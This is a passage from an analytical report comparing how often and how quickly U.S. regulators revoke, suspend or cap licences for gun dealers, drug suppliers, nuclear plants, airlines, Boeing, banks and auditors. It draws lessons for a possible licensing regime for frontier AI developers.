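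This evidence is weak, though. A few inspections that find huge numbers of violations can swing these totals. In 2019, ATF counted 657,511 violations excluding inspections with 50,000 or more, and 3.4 million including them. Fiscal 2025 was also half over before the repeal, and these ten rules mostly concern paperwork. The five listed violations showed no such decline, with 402 inspections finding them in 2023 and 197 in the first half of 2024. If the fourfold increase in revocations made dealers more careful, the effect was small.

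Josh Scharff, general counsel of the gun-safety group Brady United, told ProPublica that the policy sent a message to the whole industry to "button up". Daryl McCormick, who ran ATF's operations in Ohio and southern Indiana until 2025, worried that friction with the agency would make dealers less willing to call in tips about trafficking. Dealers are among ATF's best sources of those tips.

One revocation suggests how that could happen. Smokin' Barrel, a shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, lost its licence in early 2023 for selling a handgun to an 18-year-old, three years below the state's minimum age. Its owner says he reported the sale to the authorities himself. If so, other dealers had reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. A regulator of frontier AI would depend heavily on developers to report their own incidents, and could face the same trade-off. Raising r, the chance of revocation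 once the regulator knows about a violation, might lower d, the chance that it finds out.

### Drug suppliers during the opioid crisis

Companies and doctors that handle controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) (GAO, *Prescription Drug Control*, 2011). This registration is a licence, because handling the drugs without it is unlawful and the DEA can revoke it. The DEA can also issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a supplier before any hearing.

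DOJ OIG (2019) found that the DEA had been slow to respond to the growing diversion of opioids from legal suppliers to unauthorised users since the early 2000s, despite an epidemic of overdoses. It also found that the DEA's policies and regulations did not adequately hold suppliers to account. Policy & Medicine's *OIG Report Concludes that DEA was Slow to Respond to Opioid Diversion* (2019) adds that the DEA authorised an increase in opioid production during this time.

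FDAnews' *Inspector General Finds DEA Slow to Respond to Opioid Crisis* reports that the inspector general found the DEA had not used immediate suspension orders to stop diversion since 2013. This is not literally true, because the DEA issued one against Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, in May 2018. But if the DEA had nearly stopped using the orders, it largely gave up its fastest power while the opioid crisis was getting worse.

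A DEA registration covers a single site, so a pharmacy with one shop that loses its registration can no longer dispense any controlled drug, while a large wholesaler can supply its customers from another warehouse. In January 2017 McKesson, one of the three companies that dominate American drug wholesaling, agreed to pay $150 million over its failure to report suspicious orders. It had paid $13.25 million to settle similar allegations in 2008. In the 2017 settlement it also accepted multi-year suspensions of its registrations at warehouses in four states, but the company as a whole kept distributing drugs throughout.

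A government that licensed each AI model or data centre separately would give a frontier developer the same protection. Because the company would survive losing one licence, the regulator might find it easier to withdraw one, but the company would also have less reason to fear the loss.

### Coming back under another name

A small licensee can limit the damage in a different way, by applying again under a new business name. Chambered Group, a gun shop in the suburbs of Phoenix, lost its licence in 2023 after four inspections in five years found numerous violations. It asked a federal court to block the revocation, but the judge ruled that it had "purposefully disregarded" the regulations. In 2024 one of its co-owners applied for a licence as Chambered Custom Firearms. ATF refused, citing his role in the old business. After the policy changed, ATF invited a new application and, according to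 ProPublica, issued the licence in July 2025.

ATF checks the people who will run a gun business, so it can recognise a former owner, but a relative is harder to refuse. The law requires ATF to license any applicant who meets the requirements, and having a relative who broke the rules is not in itself a disqualification. After Adam Allen, the owner of Badger Guns in Milwaukee, lost his licence, his brother Mike arranged to take over the shop as Brew City Shooter's Supply. FOX6's *Badger Guns to reopen with new name, new owner* reported that the shop was then selling gun supplies but no guns, and that the city's police chief was worried the old problems would return.

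ATF refuses few applicants outright. In fiscal 2024 it denied 37 of the 8,815 applications it inspected, although applicants withdrew or abandoned another 2,383. The DEA had a similar weakness, and DOJ OIG criticised it for failing to investigate new applicants properly. A regulator that checks applicants poorly can revoke a licence and then unknowingly give the same people a new one.

Since May 2025, dealers have been able to reapply openly. ATF's *Protecting Second Amendment Rights* (2025) invites those who lost or surrendered their licences under the old policy to do so. In November 2024, ATF revoked the licence of the Outdoorsman's Attic in Sheridan for 15 violations and for falsifying records to hide the transfer of guns to a barred buyer, according to Smoking Gun, citing a CNN investigation. The shop was licensed again within a year. A company that expects the next government to restore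 its licence has much less to lose from revocation.

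## How often nuclear plants, mines and pathogen laboratories are closed by their regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems never to have revoked the licence of a running power reactor. It has revoked the licences of several small companies that use radioactive materials, and in 1980 it revoked the authority to operate a reactor that its owner had shut down more than five years earlier. The NRC does have the power to revoke a running reactor's licence, and its regulations let it demand sworn statements from the owner to help it decide whether to do so.

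The NRC also inspects nuclear plants far more closely than ATF inspects gun dealers. It stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which it published in May 2026, while ATF left more than 2,000 gun dealers uninspected for over a decade. In fiscal 2024 NRC staff spent about 5,960 hours inspecting and assessing each reactor, roughly a year's work for three people. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, objected in a review of 2010 that the commission audits only about 5 per cent of activities at nuclear plants each year. Even so, a reactor owner has far more reason than a gun dealer to expect the regulator to notice a violation.

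### The closure of Indian Point 1

Con Edison, a New York utility, ran Indian Point 1 from August 1962 until 31 October 1974. It shut the reactor down because the emergency core cooling system, which protects the fuel if normal cooling fails, did not meet federal requirements, according to *Approval of Decommissioning Plan and Amendment of License for Indian Point* (Taylor, 1996). The company kept its licence while the reactor sat idle. In September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists (1979) petitioned the NRC to revoke the licence.

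In February 1980 the NRC ordered Con Edison to show cause why it should keep its reactor licence. The company consented a month later, and on 19 June the NRC revoked its authority to operate the reactor. Because Con Edison had consented and had not operated the reactor since 1974, this was closer to a surrender than to an ordinary revocation.

The same petition asked the NRC to suspend the two working reactors next door, alleging serious safety problems at both. The NRC refused to shut them, according to its later *Rescission of Order*. Of the three reactors, it closed only Indian Point 1, which was producing no electricity. This does not prove that the cost of closure decided the matter, because Indian Point 1 had a defect serious enough for its owner to shut it.

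Even Indian Point 1 did not lose its licence entirely. Used fuel was still on the site, and in 1996 Taylor, the NRC's executive director, asked the commissioners to approve a plan for storing it safely and to convert the licence to one that let Con Edison possess the reactor but not operate it.

In 2022 the NRC shortened the renewed licences of the Peach Bottom and Turkey Point plants because of problems with their environmental reviews. The decision did not concern safety and closed neither plant. By September 2024 the NRC was restoring extended licences, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States*. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, which opposed the decision, refers to "revoking the licenses", but treating the decision as a revocation could inflate the count.

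### What a count of zero can show

A regulator that has never revoked a licence may still be willing to revoke one. How much we can infer from a count of zero depends on how many chances the regulator had to do so. The annual counts of operable reactors in the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* add up to 4,837 reactor-years from 1975, when the NRC took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, to 2024.

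Suppose that every reactor has the same chance, p, of losing its licence in any year. The chance of seeing no revocations in N reactor-years is then

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If p were large, a long run without a revocation would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of such a run. At that value, pN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

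For American reactors, the upper limit is 3/4,837, or about 0.62 revocations per 1,000 reactor-years. With 94 reactors, that would be one revocation every 17 years. If Indian Point 1 counts as a revocation, or if one revocation of a running reactor's licence went unnoticed, the best estimate rises from zero to 0.2 per 1,000 reactor-years and the upper limit to about 1.

These limits are loose. About 0.18 in every 1,000 American doctors lose their licences each year. If reactors had faced the same rate since 1975, the NRC would be expected to have revoked about 0.9 licences, with a 42 per cent chance of none. The reactor record therefore cannot show that the NRC revokes licences less readily than medical boards do, though it does rule out a rate like that of gun dealers in 2024, which would have led to about 12 revocations.

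The calculation also treats each reactor-year as a separate trial, although the same few commissioners decide policy for every reactor. A policy change could alter the chance for all reactors at once, as one did for gun dealers in 2021. The limit is based on the NRC's past conduct, so it is a poor guide to what new commissioners would do.

The count is even weaker evidence about r, the chance of revocation once the regulator has found a serious violation, because most reactor-years contain no violation that could justify it. If 30 reactors had been in serious violation since 1975 and all had kept their licences, the upper limit on r would be about 10 per cent. An owner with a lot to lose might still fear a 10 per cent chance, but nothing in the record suggests that the true figure is close to that.

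Frontier AI would produce evidence even more slowly. Ten licensed developers would accumulate only 100 licence-years in a decade. If none lost its licence in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent a year. For many years, developers would have to judge the regulator by its behaviour in particular cases, because there would be too little data to estimate the revocation rate reliably.

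A comparable rate for mines or pathogen laboratories would have to count only closures that the regulator ordered, since a mine may also close when its ore runs out, and a laboratory when it loses funding. It would also have to separate orders that shut a whole site from those that shut one tunnel or room. Even then, the rate would be uncertain if there were few sites. If a regulator oversaw 250 laboratories and revoked no licences in ten years, the upper limit on its revocation rate could be no lower than 1.2 per 1,000, almost seven times the doctors' rate.

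Reactors close far more often than their licences are revoked. The NRC's table lists 40 permanent shutdowns since 1955, or about 8 per 1,000 reactor-years, more than twelve times the upper limit for revocations. The table does not give reasons, and many of these reactors may have closed because they were old or unprofitable. But Indian Point 1 shows that a safety rule can close a reactor years before any change to its licence. Counting only revocations misses such closures, just as it misses doctors who surrender their licences while under investigation.

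### Shutdowns, restart conditions and inspections

The NRC can order a plant to shut down immediately if its safety or security is unacceptable, but it more often increases inspections first. Inspectors grade their findings green, white, yellow or red, from lowest to highest risk. The NRC uses these grades and performance data from the owner to place each reactor in one of five columns. Reactors in the first column receive the standard inspections. Worse performance brings extra inspections and other action, and a reactor in the fifth column has to shut down, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

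Hardly any reactors are now near that point. In July 2025 the NRC had 92 reactors in the first column, two in the second and none in the other three. In its ratings for 2025 as a whole, 90 of 95 were in the first column and five in the second. If these ratings are right, no reactor is currently a plausible candidate for revocation, and even a strict regulator would revoke no licences.

The NRC assigns these ratings itself, so they cannot show whether it is too lenient. Its data on near misses give the ratings some support. The NRC counts an event as an accident precursor if it creates at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. It found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the count began. However, 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, which ties the record for a three-year period.

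The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* accuses the NRC of treating similar problems differently. It says inspectors found several inadequate procedures and gaps in training at the LaSalle plant but took no action against the owner, whereas the NRC made the owners of H.B. Robinson and Browns Ferry fix very similar problems. It also says the NRC kept Fort Calhoun in Nebraska shut until the owner had corrected known safety problems, but allowed the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California to keep running. The organisation is a critic of the NRC, but it credits the commission with acting firmly at Fort Calhoun. The examples suggest that the NRC is willing to keep a reactor closed, though an owner may find it hard to predict when.

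Formal penalties are mild. The table shows the NRC's escalated enforcement actions, which cover the more serious violations by everyone it regulates. The figures come from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 and, for 2025, from *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises licensees.

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
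|---|---|---|
| Notices of violation without a proposed fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices of violation with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Orders and other actions | 5 | 3 |
| All escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Total of proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Source | NRC | Morgan Lewis |

None of the five orders in 2024 revoked or suspended a licence. Three recorded agreements, one banned the recipient from licensed work and one imposed a fine. Operating reactors accounted for 18 of the escalated actions in 2024 and 23 in 2025, but the NRC did not propose a fine against a reactor owner in either year.

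The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it takes this to mean that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. Leniency towards these licensees may also encourage them to report problems, whereas ATF's stricter policy gave gun dealers a reason not to report them. But the figures would look the same if the NRC were simply reluctant to fine anyone, so they cannot show that the policy works.

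A shutdown costs an owner far more than these fines. American reactors generated 781.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or about 23 million a day per reactor, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's yearbook, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). At an assumed wholesale price of four cents per kilowatt-hour, an idle reactor loses about $900,000 in sales every day, more than four times the total fines the NRC proposed in 2025.

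The NRC rarely needs to consider revocation, partly because it can require an owner to fix a fault before restarting a plant. The owner then loses money every day until it makes the repair. Revocation would cost the owner more but leave it with no reason to repair the plant. A restart condition is also less drastic than revocation, so owners have better reason to believe that the regulator will impose one. An AI regulator could similarly use hold points, which are stages at which work must stop until the regulator allows it to continue.

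A reactor can stay shut for years without losing its licence. At the end of 2024, Japan had 19 reactors that were licensed to operate but that the IAEA classed as being in suspended operation. Two others had restarted late that year after standing idle since 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster. The IAEA's category covers shutdowns for technical, economic, strategic and political reasons, so regulators did not necessarily keep all 19 shut. A count of revocations would not include any of these shutdowns, even those that lasted more than a decade.

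Owners can sometimes reverse a permanent closure. In early 2023 the owner of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had formally closed for good, asked the NRC for permission to run it again. Owners of two other closed plants made similar requests in 2024. Palisades regained its operational status in 2025 but had not restarted when the NRC issued that year's ratings.

The NRC may soon change its system of inspections and ratings. Congress required a review of the system in 2024, and the NRC staff recommended revisions to the commissioners in June 2025. The commissioners had let the staff suspend parts of their annual self-assessment of the system for 2024 and 2025, because other work ordered by Congress took priority. As a result, the NRC has less evidence about how well the ratings work as it decides how to change them.

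### Companies that use radioactive materials

The NRC also licenses companies that use radioactive materials in industry and medicine. Many of the revocations it has announced involve industrial radiography, in which companies use a strong radioactive source to look for flaws inside metal. The source can seriously injure anyone who handles it carelessly, but a radiography company may have only a few employees, and its customers can usually hire another one.

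The NRC's *KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License* (2005) revoked the licence of one such company in Missouri. In 2010 the NRC revoked the licence of another, in Montana, through *Mattingly Testing Services, Inc. Molt, MT; Order Revoking License (Effective Immediately)*. Less than four months earlier, it had amended Mattingly's licence to approve a new storage site and a new radiation safety officer, and the licence had more than five years left. The NRC can therefore go from approving routine changes to closing a business within months.

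The NRC revoked the licence of a third company, APINDE of West Virginia, after investigators found that it had submitted an inaccurate training certificate and other inaccurate information when it applied. The company also lacked a qualified radiation safety officer, according to a notice reproduced in TMIA's *NRC Revokes License of West Virginia Company*.

The NRC treated false records at a reactor more leniently. In 2024 it found that a senior technician at the Hatch nuclear plant had falsified radiation and contamination surveys needed to protect workers. The NRC sent the owner a notice of violation but did not fine it. The same year, Mistras Group, a testing company, faced an allegation that someone had wilfully falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants. The company agreed to commitments in mediation, and the NRC dropped the citation.

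These cases differ in more than the size of the companies. APINDE obtained its licence with false information, whereas one employee was responsible for the falsification at Hatch, a plant with a valid licence. An employer can dismiss a dishonest technician and check the old records, but a company that was never qualified has no safe operation to return to. The contrast is consistent with regulators sparing large licensees, but it is not strong evidence that they do.

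These revocations are too scattered to give a rate, and a simple total would mislead because it would include companies that lost their licences for not paying the annual fee. The NRC has a standard form for these cases, *Order Revoking License Within 30 Days Based on Nonpayment of License Fees*. As with doctors' lapsed licences, a count of revocations for safety reasons would have to exclude them.

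Revocation also leaves the radioactive material with the former licensee. One company that lost its licence in the 1990s still had the gauges it had used in its work. It told the NRC in two letters in late 1994 that the gauges had not left storage. The NRC later found that the company had deliberately transferred one to another firm, violating the revocation order.

A frontier developer that lost its licence would likewise still hold its model weights, which are much easier to copy and hide than a gauge. Indian Point 1 is a better precedent than outright revocation, because the NRC ended Con Edison's right to run the reactor but kept the company under a licence that still required it to look after the fuel.

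## What regulators do when the public depends on the licensee

The NRC has revoked the licences of small radiography companies but apparently never the licence of a running reactor, whose electricity a region cannot quickly replace. A licensee is hard to replace if closing it would deprive the public of a service that others cannot soon supply. If regulators let such licensees keep working even after serious violations, r would be lowest for some of the companies that could do the most damage.

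A firm can be large and still be easy to replace. Imagine a market of 100 customers in which rivals have room for five more between them. If a firm with four customers closes, all four find another supplier. If a firm with 40 customers closes, five find another supplier and 35 go without. The number who go without is

max(0, V − S),

where V is the number of customers the closed firm had and S is its rivals' spare capacity. The second firm is ten times the size of the first, and its unsafe practices probably endanger about ten times as many people. But closing it leaves 35 people without a service, while closing the small firm leaves none. A regulator that cared only about the public could sensibly close the small firm and keep the more dangerous one open. S also grows over time as rivals hire staff and buy equipment, so a slow closure does less harm than a sudden one.

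### Pilots, small operators and airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and calls most of these licences certificates. It can act against individuals within days. In October 2009 it revoked the certificates of two Northwest Airlines pilots six days after they flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while out of radio contact. Pilots can also appeal unusually fast.

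Small operators can lose their permission to fly almost as quickly. In April 2025 a sightseeing helicopter run by New York Helicopter Tours crashed into the Hudson River, killing all six people on board. The FAA grounded the company four days later, after the company fired the director of operations who had agreed to halt its flights. Tourists could still book flights over Manhattan with other operators.

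The FAA fined Southwest Airlines, one of the largest American carriers, for flying 46 aircraft in 2006 and 2007 without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It proposed a penalty of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. The case differs from the Northwest one in more than size, though the fine looks lenient by comparison. The Northwest pilots' own conduct was the danger, so grounding them removed it, whereas Southwest could inspect its aircraft and then fly them safely.

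ValuJet is a better test, because it was a sizeable airline and the FAA did stop it flying. It had grown from two aircraft to about 50 in under three years. In February 1996 an internal FAA report suggested making the airline qualify for its certificate again, but the FAA did not. On 11 May a ValuJet flight caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA inspected the airline intensively for several weeks, and on 17 June ValuJet signed an order agreeing to stop flying. It resumed flights on 30 September with a much smaller fleet.

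The FAA was willing to suspend ValuJet despite its size, probably because other airlines served most of its cities, though often at higher fares. But the FAA acted only after a disaster and with the airline's consent. The suspension lasted 15 weeks, so even ValuJet is not an example of a large airline losing its licence permanently.

### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that would let them fly again, and told Boeing that it would not allow any expansion of MAX production (FAA, 2024). The limit was 38 aircraft a month. A six-week audit then found multiple apparent breaches of quality-control rules at Boeing and its supplier Spirit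 AeroSystems. The FAA still let Boeing keep its production certificate, which allows the company to mass-produce designs the FAA has approved.

The FAA had already taken a different permission away from Boeing, the authority to issue the airworthiness certificate that every new aircraft needs. It revoked that authority for the MAX in 2019, after the second of two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). This was a much smaller loss than losing the right to build aircraft, because FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead and Boeing could keep building and delivering. The FAA returned the authority for alternating weeks in September 2025 and in full in July 2026, after finding comparable quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

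The FAA also raised the production limit to 42 a month in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025) and supported a further increase to 47 in May 2026 (AviationPros, *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*). It is unclear whether a formal cap still exists. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA lifted it in March 2026 and moved to performance-based oversight, but Shepardson, writing four months later, mentions only the increase to 42 and the FAA's support for 47.

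The FAA still reviews production increases before they happen. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that in November 2026 the agency added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington. Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the new line there or speed up production. These reviews work as hold points, but Boeing's certificate now covers more than it did when the panel blew out.

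The cap had little effect on Boeing at first, because the company did not reach 38 a month until 2025, partly because its workers went on strike in late 2024. As production recovered, the cap began to constrain it, and Boeing now plans its increases around FAA reviews. Kelly Ortberg, its chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that its existing 737 factory could not build 57 a month under current safety and quality processes, though Boeing had once hoped to reach that rate there. This suggests that the company is accepting slower production in exchange for better quality, although the cap may not be the main reason, since Boeing also has customers to win back.

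Closing Boeing's production lines would have left airlines with almost no alternative. In April 2026 the company had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order, and anyone ordering a new MAX would not receive it until the 2030s. Airbus, the only rival of similar size, also has a long queue of orders. In the terms of the invented market, V is very large and S is close to zero.

### The power to end a bank's charter

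A national bank in the United States operates under a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. In 1992 Congress gave the OCC the power, which bankers call the death penalty, to end the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, if a court convicts a bank under section 1956 or 1957 of the federal criminal code, the two main money-laundering statutes, the OCC must announce that it intends to terminate the charter and must schedule a hearing. For some related offences, such as wilfully breaking the rules on reporting cash, the OCC can choose whether to do so.

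Even a compulsory hearing does not have to end in revocation. The OCC must consider how much senior executives knew about the crime, whether the bank had policies to prevent it, whether it cooperated with investigators, and what controls it has added since. It must also consider whether ending the charter would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit, so Congress made the difficulty of replacing a bank part of the legal test. A well-funded bank also has an advantage on two other factors, because it can cooperate fully and add controls before the hearing.

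As of autumn 2024, the OCC had never used the power, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Large banks had avoided convictions that would require a hearing. HSBC, which let through more than $881 million of Mexican and Colombian drug money, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 and paid $1.9 billion. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company meets certain conditions. U.S. Bancorp made a similar agreement in 2018. Riggs National Bank pleaded guilty to a banking crime in 2005, but another bank, PNC, had already agreed to buy it, and the 1992 law exempts anyone who takes over a guilty bank in good faith.

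Daniel Stipano, who worked on money-laundering rules at the OCC for 30 years, told American Banker that a hearing for a significant bank could harm the wider financial system and economy. Depositors might start withdrawing their money as soon as the OCC announced the hearing, whatever it later decided. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement official, called the regulators' record "kind of outrageous" and blamed a fear of putting people out of work.

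This record is weaker evidence that size protects a bank than it first appears, because if the OCC has never used the law, it has spared small banks as well as large ones. The record does show how prosecutors can make a regulator's power irrelevant. The OCC can hold a hearing only after a conviction, so the prosecutors' choice of charge can determine whether it gets to hold one.

### TD Bank and Wells Fargo

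That choice decided the case of TD Bank, the American retail arm of a large Canadian bank. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with the help of five employees. One drug dealer deposited over $1 million in cash in a single day more than once. In 2021 an employee asked how one of his transactions was not money laundering, and a colleague replied that it "100% is".

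On 10 October 2024 TD became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. But the charge came under section 371, the general federal conspiracy law, and a conviction under that section does not lead to a charter hearing (Department of Justice, 2024). In a letter to the Attorney General, Warren (2024), a senator on the banking committee, accused the department of "absurd legal gymnastics". She pointed out that the reporting offences could have led to an optional hearing, but that the bank's holding company, which the 1992 law does not cover, had pleaded guilty to them.

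| Who pleads guilty, and to what | Charter hearing under the 1992 law |
|---|---|
| A bank, to money laundering (sections 1956 and 1957) | Compulsory |
| A bank, to certain reporting offences | Optional |
| A bank, to conspiracy under section 371 (TD Bank) | None |
| A holding company, to reporting offences (TD's holding company) | None |

Warren's explanation is plausible. Section 1956 contains its own conspiracy offence, so prosecutors could have charged a conspiracy to launder money under that section, and a conviction would have required a hearing. But her letter does not prove that they chose section 371 to spare TD the hearing. Guilty pleas are negotiated, and Stipano had said shortly before that he would be surprised if any bank pleaded guilty to money laundering itself. The compulsory hearing probably makes convictions rarer, because no bank will agree to a plea that puts its charter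 at risk, so prosecutors would have to win at trial.

TD's other penalties were heavy. It agreed to pay $3.09 billion in total (Banking Dive) and accepted five years of probation, with independent monitors for three and four years under separate agreements (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC capped the assets of TD's two American retail banks at $434 billion, their level on 30 September 2024, and required its permission for new branches and products (Fortune, 2024). If TD misses its deadlines for fixing the problems, the OCC can make the banks cut their assets by up to 7 per cent, or about $30 billion (OCC fact sheet, 2024).

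TD shrank further than the cap required. By July 2025 it had cut its American assets to $386 billion, selling securities and running down loans to make room for more promising business, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. The cap was still in force in fiscal 2026, as American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* reported. TD spent $561 million that year on repairing its controls and expects the work to continue through 2027, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It also plans to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve.

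Wells Fargo's cap lasted longer, for more than seven years. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve issued an order limiting the bank to $1.95 trillion in assets. Before the cap could be lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and pass an outside review. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 and ended the rest of the order the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026). While the cap was in force, Wells Fargo's rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

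An asset cap hurts a bank's shareholders without cutting off its existing customers. Like a reactor's restart conditions, it also gives the bank a reason to fix the problem. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, said in January 2023 that the agency would actively consider growth restrictions for banks that failed to fix known problems. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* treats the TD cap as fulfilling that pledge.

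Because regulators are more willing to impose a cap than to revoke a licence, a cap can be the stronger deterrent. To take invented numbers, suppose revocation would cost a bank 100 units, but its regulator would revoke in only one serious case out of 100. A cap would cost the bank 10 units, and the regulator would impose one in half of such cases. For a bank that has been caught, the expected cost is then 1 unit from revocation and 5 units from a cap. A low r for revocation therefore need not mean that a regulator is powerless.

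A cap on growth keeps a bank from taking on much more risk of the same kind, but an AI developer with a fixed number of customers could still train a far more dangerous model. A limit on computing power would limit that danger better, although better training methods would make it less effective over time.

### Arthur Andersen

The case of Arthur Andersen shows that a government can bring down a very large firm. Andersen was one of five accountancy firms that audited nearly all of America's biggest companies, and it employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, does not let convicted felons audit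 them, and Andersen stopped doing so by the end of August.

Andersen's conviction automatically barred it from auditing public companies, so no regulator had to decide whether it deserved to close. Many clients had left before the trial because an audit is of little use once investors stop trusting the auditor. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, ruling that the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing was left of the firm, and the government could not restore it the way it could have refunded a mistaken fine.

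Andersen was huge, but its clients could replace it. The four remaining large firms took over most of its audits and hired many of its auditors, so S grew as Andersen shrank. Auditors can change employers in weeks, but a reactor or an aircraft factory can't be moved to another company that quickly.

The closure also made each of the four remaining firms harder to replace. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors gave it a deferred prosecution agreement and a $456 million penalty. A conviction might have left large companies with only three firms to choose from, and fewer in practice, because an auditor must be independent of its client. There are also few frontier AI developers, so a regulator that closed one would find it harder to close the next.

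Deferred prosecution agreements became much more common after 2002. Andersen's collapse, which lawyers often credit for this, was surely an influence, but Justice Department guidance from 1999 had already told prosecutors to consider the harm that charging a company would do to innocent employees and shareholders. Andersen's collapse may also have led people to overestimate the damage a conviction does. TD pleaded guilty to a serious crime and two years later was planning new branches. The combination of a conviction and an automatic ban ruined Andersen, whose business depended on trust.

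### Why large licensees keep their licences

These cases suggest the hypothesis that regulators respond to serious violations by hard-to-replace licensees with fines, monitors or limits on growth, and leave the licence in place. Boeing, TD and Wells Fargo fit this hypothesis. ValuJet and Andersen do not contradict it, because their customers could go elsewhere. But these are famous cases, and a fair test would need a list of all serious violations by large and small firms. The clearest refutation would be a regulator revoking the licence of a firm whose customers had no other supplier. Such a revocation is least likely when the government itself is the customer, as it is for companies that supply AI to the military.

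Regulators can be lenient even when licensees are easy to replace, as ATF was with gun dealers before 2021, so the hypothesis does not hold in reverse. Revoking the licence of a replaceable business harms the public less, but someone still has to want to revoke it.

Large firms can afford compliance departments, so they may comply better. This could explain a low revocation rate, but not a low conditional rate. TD had a compliance department and still left most of its transactions unmonitored for six years. A more plausible explanation is that large firms are easier to reform. A violation at a large firm may involve only one division or a few managers, and the firm can replace them, which a sole pilot or a five-person radiography firm cannot do.

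Large firms can also defend themselves better. TD's plea is the best evidence, since the details of the charge protected its charter. But if good lawyers were the main protection, rich firms would survive even when customers could replace them. Andersen had excellent lawyers and fought the charge at trial, but it still lost its audit business. This is only one case, and lawyers probably make more difference in negotiations, where outsiders see only the result.

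Most of the cases fit the explanation that closing the company would do more harm than the violation. This explains the treatment of Boeing and matches Stipano's account of the OCC's thinking, and the 1992 law requires the OCC to consider a version of it. If so, a regulator may be right to leave the licence in place. But the regulator risks overestimating the harm, because much of what it knows about the consequences of a closure comes from the company it might close.

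Whether the threat of revocation deters large firms depends partly on why they keep their licences. If they keep them only because they behave well, a firm that starts behaving badly should expect to lose its licence. If their lawyers protect them, a legislature could give the regulator better lawyers or write a law with fewer loopholes. But if closure would do more harm than the violation, a stern announcement won't deter the company, because it knows the regulator will still prefer a lesser penalty. The regulator would first have to make closure less harmful. In American banking, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, does this for banks that run out of money. It often sells a failed bank to a healthy one over a weekend, and customers can use their accounts on Monday under the new bank's name.

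## How long it takes to remove a licence

Removing a licence for misconduct usually takes a year or more, although the FDIC can move a failed bank's customers to a new owner over a weekend. Disciplinary cases against California doctors take about three years from complaint to outcome, far longer than it takes to train an AI model. Regulators can act much faster against urgent dangers, but they must then hold a prompt hearing, which they do not always do.

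### The steps of an ordinary case

When a patient complains to the Medical Board of California, staff in the board's complaint unit gather the medical records. If the complaint is about the quality of care, a medical consultant reviews them. Most complaints end at this stage. In the year to June 2025, the unit closed 7,584 complaints and sent 1,012 for investigation, according to the board's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025).

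If investigators find evidence of a violation, the board passes the case to the state Attorney General's office. Lawyers there must be able to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil lawsuits. That year they received 441 cases from the board, rejected 56 and sent 89 back for further investigation, according to California's *Attorney General’s Annual Report on Accusations Prosecuted for Department of Consumer Affairs* (2026).

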